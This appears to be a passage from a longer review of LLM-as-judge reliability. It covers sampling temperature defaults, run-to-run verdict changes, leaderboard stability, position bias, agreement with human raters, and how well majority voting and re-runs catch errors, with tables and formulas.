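### A safety tool that left the temperature unset

Japan's AI Safety Institute released aisev, an open-source tool for testing language models, in September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). The tool uses a language model to pass or fail other models' answers. In safety testing, such verdicts can decide whether a developer releases a system.

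Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that the tool aisev called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable), so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0 without notice. On items near the boundary between pass and fail, verdicts changed between identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs. Someone who ran the tool only once would not have seen this inconsistency.

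Setting the temperature to 0 removed some of these changes but not all. Tamba made 690 calls to models of three tiers from two providers, under five sampling configurations. In the configuration that let the model consider only the most likely next token, one or two of seven items still changed verdict between identical runs. With no random sampling left, these changes presumably came from small differences in how the servers computed the probabilities. Tamba picked the items because they were borderline, so the result doesn't mean that 14–29% of verdicts in a full safety test would change.

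### Settings that users can't choose

*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common flaws in software built on language models, includes leaving the temperature unset. Defaults differ between providers and models and can change over time, so a program may start to behave differently even though nobody has edited it. The catalogue recommends setting the temperature explicitly every time.

Several newer models don't allow a temperature of 0. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rejected it in the experiments for *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), which had to use the providers' defaults instead. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 also rejects it. Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature setting, along with two related sampling controls, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). Google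 accepts lower temperatures for Gemini 3, but its developer guide recommends 1.0 and warns that lower values may hurt performance on complex tasks, as *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) notes.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reached three of its four judges through Kaggle Benchmarks, a service that sets the temperature and seed itself and doesn't report them. When the researchers resent earlier prompts, the score changed on 7 of 1,152 items for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. No score changed for Gemma 4 26B, which they reached directly at temperature 0.

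Changes on 1% of items or fewer suggest that a judge can be quite consistent even when its user doesn't know the temperature. The comparison is rough because the format of the call changed between the two rounds, which may account for some of the differences. The 1,152 items may also include some that the researchers sent only once, in which case the share that changed among repeated prompts was higher.

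### What re-runs do to a leaderboard

Leaderboards are one of the main uses of hosted judges, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* measured how much leaderboard rankings depend on a single run. After the pilot with 50 prompts, four judges compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer. All four judged answers to the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, and three also judged answers to the 805 general instructions in AlpacaEval 2. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times at temperature 0 on one cloud platform.

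Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and 13.5% of the AlpacaEval comparisons. Where its verdict changed, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. Across all comparisons, two runs disagreed about 5% of the time. The next table shows all four judges' results on Arena-Hard and how often two runs put different models in the top three or top five.

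| Judge | Comparisons that ever changed | Two runs disagree | Top three differs | Top five differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14% | 5.2% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 3.6% | 0% | 53% |

(The ranges depend on how one breaks exact ties between models.)

The right-hand columns depend more on how close the models are to each other than on the judge. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but two models were so nearly tied for fifth place that a handful of changes swapped them. Gemini changed far more verdicts without altering its top five. No judge moved any model from beating the reference to losing to it, or the reverse.

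A ranking can stay the same even when many verdicts change, because each model's win rate is an average over many prompts. The variance of a win-or-lose verdict is half the rate at which two runs disagree. With 5% disagreement and 500 prompts, the standard deviation of a model's win rate from run to run is √(0.05 ÷ 2 ÷ 500), or about 0.7 percentage points. If each run used a fresh set of 500 prompts, the standard deviation of a win rate near 50% would be about 2.2 points, and a perfectly repeatable judge would reduce it only to about 2.1.

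The study's own resampling leads to the same conclusion. On Arena-Hard with Gemini as judge, the uncertainty from having only 500 prompts left six of the nine neighbouring pairs in a list of ten models statistically unresolved. The judge's run-to-run noise alone would have left three unresolved, and both sources together still left six. The corresponding numbers for AlpacaEval were four, two and four. For every judge, adding run-to-run noise to the uncertainty from the choice of prompts left at most one more pair unresolved. The study concludes that Arena-Hard gaps below 3 points don't support a ranking, and re-running the judge would do little to change that.

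Very small gaps are an exception, because noise can reverse the order. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick won 39.6% of its comparisons and Llama 3.3 70B won 39.3%. Noise as large as Gemini's should reverse their order in roughly a third of runs, and Gemini's verdicts reversed it in four of ten.

Changing the judge altered the results more than rerunning the same judge did. The study listed 15 results that one would expect from the models' price tiers, release order or reputation. Twelve of them held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Two Arena-Hard rankings from the same Sonnet judge typically ordered about 2 of the 45 pairs of models differently, while the rankings from Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differed on about 5. Some long Arena-Hard answers had been cut off, and judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers.

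The true rates of changed verdicts may be higher, because the study didn't turn off caching. Haiku's near-perfect record could partly reflect stored replies.

### An audit with a rank correlation of 0.40

The lowest figures come from Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They planned to study whether a judge can tell from part of a solution if the answer will be right. Before collecting data, they set a minimum level of consistency for the judge. The judge fell short in both of their campaigns, so they never studied the original question. They logged 52,988 attempted requests, but the two main results are based on 31 small rankings and 100 repeated requests.

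In the first campaign, Zhu and Zhang used Qwen3.7-Plus at temperature 0 to estimate the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. The model received the solutions one at a time, and often only part of a solution. They ranked the four solutions by these probabilities, repeated the procedure and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required.

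The probabilities hardly changed between runs, with a median difference of 0.007, but the probabilities for different solutions in the same group were even closer together. In a typical group, all four lay within about 0.011 of one another, and the two closest differed by 0.0000000003. Twelve of the 32 repeated groups contained an exact tie. For about 84% of the problems, the solutions were either all correct or all wrong, so there was no right order for the judge to find.

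The statistic also makes small changes in ranking look large. With four items, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.80, and moving one item by two places lowers it to 0.40. The median correlation was highest, at 0.77, when the judge was given half of each solution. It was zero when the judge was given a quarter, where the solutions had barely begun to differ. It was also zero when the judge was given the full solutions, where equally correct ones got almost the same probability.

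The second campaign asked the judge to rank ten solutions in a single reply. A day later, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 of these requests again, byte for byte, and this time counted exact matches. Of the 100 rankings, 78 came back unchanged, short of the required 99%. Because the 0.78 is a share of identical rankings, it can't be compared with the 0.40. Other measures give very different results for the same 100 replies.

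| What has to match | Share that matched |
|---|---|
| The order of all ten solutions | 78% |
| The top choice | 95% |
| The order of any two solutions | 98.6% |

A ranking of ten items contains 45 pairs, and two rankings match exactly only if they order every pair the same way. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by a swap of two adjacent items.

These results are compatible with the agreement of 90% or more that other studies found at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues asked for one choice between two responses, and the closest equivalents here are the 95% and the 98.6%, although the 98.6% is somewhat inflated because many of the pairs in a ranking are easy. The 0.40 is mostly due to the task, and the 0.78 to the strict definition of a match. Zhu and Zhang say that their task design created the near-ties, and that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that neither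 requirement could be met.

They later tested the same judge on problems that each had one correct solution and nine with a deliberate error. Over four passes a few minutes apart, the result changed in only 19 of 765 comparisons (2.5%) between the correct solution and a wrong one.

Averaging helps only when there is a real difference to find. In a simulation of the first task, 500 samples per reading raised the median correlation to only 0.57, because no number of samples can put exact ties in order. But in a simulation of the ten-way ranking, where each final ranking combined five separate ones, two final rankings matched exactly 98% of the time.

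### Does a hosted judge change overnight?

Zhu and Zhang first attributed the 22 changed rankings to something that happened at the provider overnight. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day, at least two hours apart, and compared runs from the same day with runs from different days. They repeated the test over five more days and with three other providers. The figures are median shares of identical ten-way rankings.

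| Judge | Same day | Different days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, first test (two days) | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, second test (five days) | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, four-provider test (two days) | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (two days) | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4.1 (two days) | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Mistral Small (two days) | 74.0% | 74.0% |

Waiting a day before repeating the verdicts made no measurable difference to how often they agreed. The apparent overnight drift was noise that the researchers could have seen in a single afternoon. However, some days were noisier than others, with agreement within a day ranging from 78.0% to 82.5% in the five-day test. Nothing the researchers recorded would have predicted which day would have the lowest agreement.

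Users can't rely on the technical details returned with each reply to detect changes in verdicts. In the original 100 repeats, 22 rankings changed between the two days, but every such field that Zhu and Zhang recorded, including the model's name, stayed the same. OpenAI's replies also include a "fingerprint" meant to identify the system's configuration. It took 19 different values in one day, and runs with matching fingerprints agreed slightly less often (85.4%) than runs with different ones (88.4%).

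Running a model on private hardware with batch-invariant kernels helped, but less than expected. In Zhu and Zhang's test, exact agreement was 98.7% on a quiet server and 89.3% when eight other streams of requests ran alongside (excluding malformed replies). Rane had got perfect repetition from such kernels with a different model and setup. The kernels evidently don't guarantee perfect repetition in every setup, so they are worth testing under a realistic load before relying on them.

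A week of tests on one version also can't rule out slower or rarer changes, or show what happens when the version changes. Users sometimes have to change versions. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, so *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* used its successor for a replication.

Asking a model the same questions every day can reveal a sudden change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this twice a day with several chatbots and plotted their daily averages. For scores that could be positive or negative, it averaged the absolute values, because the ordinary average stayed near zero for every model and could have stayed there even if a chatbot had become much more extreme in both directions.

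### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* shows how well an average can hide changes in individual scores. It uses GPT-4o mini to score the output of 39 models on qualities such as factual correctness. To test the judge, the team had it score 200 cases per task ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed.

The average over all cases was very stable, with a 95% interval between 0.009 and 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the quality. The score of a single case had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 across runs. If the errors on different cases are independent, averaging 200 cases reduces a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.05/√200, or about 0.0035, which gives a 95% interval about 0.014 wide. That is in the middle of the reported range, so the errors seem to have mostly cancelled out.

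An average standard deviation of 0.05 may also hide much larger changes in individual scores. Suppose a score can only be 0 or 1. If one case in six gets a different score in one run out of ten and the others never change, the average standard deviation is 0.05.

Even the small noise in the average matters because so many models have similar scores. The 39 summarization scores run from 0.46 to 0.78, so neighbours are on average only about 0.008 apart, and the team recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers. The choice of judge affects the scores more than the noise between runs does. When GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 scored the same cases, the standard deviation between judges was 0.10 to 0.22, two to four times the deviation between runs. Running GPT-4o mini more often wouldn't reduce the differences between judges.

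In Yorke's test of GPT-4.1, re-running the default setup changed 21.2% of the outcomes but moved the overall score by only about one point. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better could accept that, but someone training a model on the individual outcomes would be using many preferences that a second run would have changed.

Studies that report only averages don't show how stable individual verdicts are. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, ran its main grader three times and got scores of 0.852, 0.848 and 0.845 for agreement with physicians' labels. Many verdicts could have changed between runs without changing these scores much, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

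Businesses often act on single scores, for example to decide which customer queries need a person's attention. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five judges rate real answers from a company's chatbot for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times each at temperatures 0 and 1. The judges' average scores were about the same at both temperatures, but scores for individual answers varied, most for completeness. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the accuracy of a few answers 0 in some runs and 1 in others.

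Lowering the temperature to 0 made Gemini almost perfectly consistent and clearly helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It did little for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more. Some of the variation may come from the software misreading replies in the wrong format. Haiku was by far the most consistent judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, but there it chose between two answers, and the platform may have reused stored replies. A company that asks Haiku to score completeness from 0 to 1 therefore can't count on the same consistency.

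## Studies that measure consistency and accuracy together

Few studies run a judge repeatedly on the same cases and also compare its verdicts with a reference. In those that do, the judges' verdicts are usually consistent but agree only moderately with people's. Consistency and accuracy rise together on some tasks, mostly ones with a right answer, but seem unrelated on others.

### Twelve judges mark student essays

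The most thorough of these studies is Sunkavalli's audit from August 2026. Besides the 977 Portuguese practice essays, it covers 1,400 English student essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored each essay independently. All twelve judges scored each Portuguese essay three times, but only eleven did the same for the English ones, because the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses in advance, but outsiders can't confirm the date because the public copy of the plan went online only after data collection.

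On the Portuguese essays, nine judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, while the other three, all from Amazon's Nova range, needed two runs. At temperature 0, the cheap judges reached a dependability of 0.90 to 1.00 with one run.

The judges differed widely in severity. On a scale from 0 to 1000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 189 points below, a gap of 219 points between the two judges. Lowering the temperature to 0 didn't fix this, because it changed no judge's average by more than nine points.

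The human scores for these essays are a weak reference. They come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and each essay has only one set of scores, with no record of who gave them. The scores' accuracy is unknown, so the judges' correlations with them (0.47 to 0.56) may make the judges look worse than they are. The 219-point gap between the two judges doesn't depend on the human scores, and it means that at least one judge is off by 110 points or more on average.

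The English essays allow a fairer test because the difference between the two trained raters shows how much error to expect from a competent person. Sunkavalli measured both as root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight. Each essay set has its own scale.

| English essay set | Best judge's error | Difference between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
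| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best judge on set 8, Qwen3-32B, beat the human benchmark, but the best judges on the other three sets did not. The two raters agreed least on set 8, which made its benchmark easier to beat. Picking the best of eleven judges for each set also favours the judges, so the three losses are fairly convincing.

Averaging repeated scores did little to improve accuracy. With the average of three runs, the judges' typical error on the Portuguese essays was 191 points. The pooled variance between runs implies an error of about 194 points for a single run and about 189 for an unlimited number of runs. Subtracting each judge's average severity, which Sunkavalli estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the error to 160 points.

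A steady bias can cause many wrong decisions when the scores determine who passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Correcting for Nova Lite's severity cut this to 10%, but another 16% of the essays then passed despite failing on the human scores.

More expensive models weren't reliably more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with the human scores, but its typical error was 216 points, compared with 165 for the much cheaper Llama 4 Maverick, because Opus marked far more harshly. Upgrading a judge can also change how harshly it scores without affecting its consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, although a single run of either version was dependable. Repeating runs of either version alone would not have revealed the shift. Sunkavalli found that scoring the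 same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study.

### Are more consistent judges more accurate?

Norman and colleagues measured consistency and accuracy for 17 judges but published no correlation between them. The following figures, newly calculated from their tables, are Spearman rank correlations between test-retest consistency and Cohen's kappa against each benchmark's labels.

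| Benchmark | All 17 judges | Without Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human preference) | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| JudgeBench (objective correctness) | 0.37 | 0.62 |

On MT-Bench, how often a judge repeats its verdicts barely predicts how well it agrees with people, partly because the judges' kappas are so close together (0.38 to 0.51) that their order is partly noise. On JudgeBench, the two may be related. The correlation across all 17 judges is 0.37, which could easily be chance, since the usual standard of significance requires about 0.49. Removing the judge that fits the pattern worst raises the correlation to 0.62, which is significant.

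The margin model predicts that consistency and accuracy will be linked on objective tasks for judges that can solve the problems. Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges show such a link on SummaC, where balanced accuracy against human labels rose in the same order as consistency, from 59% for Llama 3.1 70B to 70% for the DeepSeek model and 79% for Qwen3-32B. The order was the same on MT-Bench, where accuracy against the majority human preference was 56%, 67% and 72%. The relationship therefore isn't limited to objective tasks, although three judges are too few to say much.

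Low consistency also limits accuracy. If a judge passes a piece of work in 60% of runs and fails it in 40%, a single run has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, which is reason enough not to use the judge for decisions that depend on one run.

High consistency is much weaker evidence in a judge's favour. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on a local computer. The judges scored 300 answers from a very small GPT-2 model three times each, on a scale of 0 to 100, using a rubric that described five score ranges. Nine people scored the same answers.

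| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average severity (positive means too generous) | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Noisy human scores can't explain the weak correlations, because the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. That is unusually high for open-ended answers, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were obviously bad. The judges' accuracy also varied by subject. On mathematics, the correlation with the human scores was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen, although each figure comes from only 60 answers.

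*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy in a harder task, marking passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities and assigning each passage to a category. Across three identical runs, the judge's categories agreed 87.5% of the time on average. But in Hausa, its passages matched the human ones with an F1 of 0.08 when the boundaries had to be exact and 0.20 when partial overlap counted. The human annotators also agreed with one another much less than the judge agreed with itself, so inconsistency in the human annotations may explain part of the gap.

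*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that the type of question matters. Five models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) and three human raters scored the same answers in eight Indian languages.

| What they scored | Judge with human | Human with human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
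| Whether the answer contained hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |

The judges came close to human agreement only where the requirements were checkable. On the other two rubrics, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. The study didn't compare repeated runs, so it provides evidence about accuracy but not about test-retest consistency.

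### A judge that is consistent because it is biased

Qwen 3 8B weakens the correlations above because it had the highest consistency but the second-lowest JudgeBench kappa of the 17, at 0.289. Norman and colleagues call high consistency alongside a strong position bias the "consistency–bias paradox", and they also found it in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict each time the answers appear in the same order, but its verdict changes when they are swapped.

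Norman and colleagues give Qwen 3 8B a position bias of 0.192, which they define as how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. By that definition, one position won about 69% of the time, which doesn't fit Qwen's position flip rate of 18.9% on the same benchmark. If the judge calls no ties, each flipped case can move the first answer's share by only half a case, so the bias could be at most about 0.095. The published figure is probably the difference between the two positions' shares, in which case one position won about 60% of the time. Either way, nearly all of Qwen's flips must have favoured the same position.

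On JudgeBench, the order of the answers accounts for about half of Qwen's errors. Its verdict flipped in 36.7% of cases when the answers were swapped, and each flip means that one of the two verdicts was wrong. Flips therefore produce an error rate of about 18%, out of a total of 35.5%. In the remaining errors, the judge presumably preferred the wrong answer in both orders.

Position flips are a much better guide to accuracy than identical re-runs. Calculated the same way, the rank correlation between a judge's position flip rate and its kappa is −0.83 on MT-Bench and −0.89 on JudgeBench. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, for the reason just given. Even so, someone limited to two runs per case learns more from swapping the order of the answers than from repeating the same prompt.

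### Accuracy depends on the reference

A judge's accuracy may depend on who supplies the reference labels, but its test-retest consistency does not. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 SummEval summaries with two sets of human ratings. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with ratings from three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with ratings from five crowdworkers.

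The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't guessing. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did, so the two groups seem to have applied different standards. Making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. Haldar and Hockenmaier found the same disagreement between the two groups, with an alpha between them of at most 0.25 on each of the four qualities rated. Anyone who calls a larger judge "more accurate" on such a task needs to say whose ratings it agrees with.

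### Consistency, accuracy and usefulness in training

Developers also use judges to produce rewards for training other models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this use in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They had Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-oss 20B check medical and scientific answers against rubric criteria, calling each judge five times on the same items. They measured each judge's accuracy and used its verdicts to train two small Qwen models. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined verdict of three stronger models (GPT-oss 120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2), not with people.

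The study first compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings had higher repeat agreement in seven of eight combinations of judge, trained model and subject. In all four combinations with GPT-oss 20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the verdicts. Even so, training with GPT-oss 20B's ratings gave better models in seven of eight comparisons.

The higher repeat agreement is partly a product of the formula, which gives ratings credit for near misses:

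agreement = 1 − (difference between the two scores ÷ 10)

A true/false judge whose runs disagree on one item in ten gets 0.90, and so does a judge whose ratings on a 0–10 scale differ by one point on average, even though most pairs of its ratings may differ. The result therefore doesn't show that a 0–10 scale makes exact verdicts more repeatable.

The benefit for training probably comes from the finer scale. The training method compares eight answers to the same question and provides no training signal when all eight receive the same reward. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings. Most of the gains were small, such as a rise from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench. Another language model, GPT-oss 120B, graded these final tests.

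Comparisons within the true/false format are easier to interpret. The judge was most consistent when it gave a verdict with no explanation, but giving the verdict first and then an explanation was the most accurate option in five of eight settings and produced the best trained model in 12 of 16.

When the judge checked all of a rubric's criteria in one call instead of one at a time, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and so did repeat agreement. Qwen2.5-3B also became more lenient, especially on criteria near the start and in the middle of the list. The earlier checklist experiments found that separate calls improved accuracy, and this one shows that they can also make verdicts more repeatable.

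### What a majority vote can fix

Averaging or voting over several runs removes random errors and can make verdicts more accurate as well as more stable. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three ways of using each judge on SummaC, measuring balanced accuracy against human labels.

| Judge | One run (average) | Majority of three runs | One run without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
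| DeepSeek model | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than an average single run and 1.4 to 3.0 points higher than a run without sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but their evidence is weak because the drop from an average single run was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation between ordinary runs.

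Yang and colleagues found that voting barely helped their judges. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge is an odd example, because voting shouldn't help a judge that is wrong more than half the time. If its errors had been independent, five votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

Their model explains the general result better. It assumes that a judge has a different chance q of being right on each case, and that q follows a beta distribution whose average is the judge's accuracy a. The correlation ρ between the errors of repeated runs sets how far q spreads out. If ρ is 0, every case has the same q and the votes are independent. As ρ approaches 1, q approaches 0 or 1 on every case, so the judge is either always right or always wrong about it. With an odd number of votes K, the chance that the majority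 is right is

P = Σ C(K, j) × B(as + j, (1 − a)s + K − j) ÷ B(as, (1 − a)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

The sum runs over every j larger than K/2, C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes from K, and B is the beta function. On LLMBar, this model's predictions had a median error of 0.008, compared with 0.078 for predictions that assumed independent votes.

The model's predictions below are for a judge that is right 85% of the time and whose errors correlate at 0.68, which is typical of the MiniMax judges.

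| Votes | Accuracy if errors were independent | Accuracy with ρ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 85.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 86.0% |

For the Qwen3 judges, ρ was as high as 0.97, and the predicted gain is practically zero.

High error correlation between runs amounts to high consistency. A judge that nearly always repeats its verdicts also repeats its mistakes, so a second vote adds almost no information. Voting helps most when a judge is right more often than not but inconsistent, as Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges were at temperature 0.6. If both labels on SummaC were equally common, Yang and colleagues' model would predict gains of roughly 0.6 to 1.6 points for those three judges. The actual gains were somewhat larger, but still small.

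A few votes usually provide most of the benefit of majority voting. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), a judge decided whether two transcripts meant the same thing. Its correlation with human scores rose from 0.854 with one round of judging to 0.863 with a majority vote over three rounds. Five rounds gave a lower overall correlation than three.

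More votes can also make a verdict less accurate. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, on the one-fifth of coding checks that GPT-oss 120B usually got wrong, its verdict was correct 10.5% of the time with one vote, 6.5% with three and 4.4% with five. With all nine votes it was 0% by definition, because the same nine runs were used to identify these checks.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that when there are more than two possible verdicts, the right one needs only to be the most common for a vote to select it. If a judge gives the right score in 40% of runs and two wrong scores in 35% and 25%, enough votes will produce the right score, but if the right score stays at 40% and a wrong one comes up in 45% of runs, enough votes will almost always produce the wrong one.

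Using several different judges helps only as far as their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges with ρ = 0.21, this comes to 3.5 votes, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Five runs of one judge with ρ = 0.95 count as only 1.04 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a nine-judge panel was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The panel matched its best member or did slightly worse. A mixed panel is therefore more informative than repeated runs of one very consistent judge, but much less informative than its size suggests.

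### Does disagreement between runs reveal errors?

A developer could run the judge twice and send any case with conflicting verdicts to a person. When two runs disagree about a two-way choice, one of them must be wrong, and half the time it will be the first. The share of first-run errors that a second run contradicts is therefore

share of errors caught = (disagreement between runs ÷ 2) ÷ error rate

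The figures below come from applying this formula to Norman and colleagues' JudgeBench results, for a second run with the answers in the same order and for one with them swapped. They are approximate because they assume that the judges never called a tie.

| Judge | Error rate | Errors caught by an identical re-run | Errors caught by swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 35.5% | 3% | 52% |
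| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.6% | 16% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.4% | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.9% | 22% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4% | 30% | 25% |

Disagreement between two runs is a useful warning of error when the judge is good. When two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 disagree, the first verdict has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with about 3% when they agree. For Qwen 3 8B, agreement provides almost no assurance, because the verdict still has a 35% chance of being wrong. Even with Opus, an identical re-run repeats about 70% of the errors.

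Research on question answering has found similar results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) collected 265,000 samples on difficult science and mathematics questions and found that agreement between a model's answers was a positive but weak sign that they were correct. Its usefulness depended on the model and the number of possible answers. The models were answering questions rather than judging work, so agreement may be a stronger or weaker sign of accuracy for judges.

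The hardest errors to catch are those that a model makes every time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which error detectors that relied on consistency did worse than chance on such cases, because they mistook consistent wrong answers for confident right ones. GPT-oss 120B was usually wrong on a fifth of its coding checks. On those checks, about nine runs in ten gave the wrong verdict, so a second run would seldom have revealed the error.
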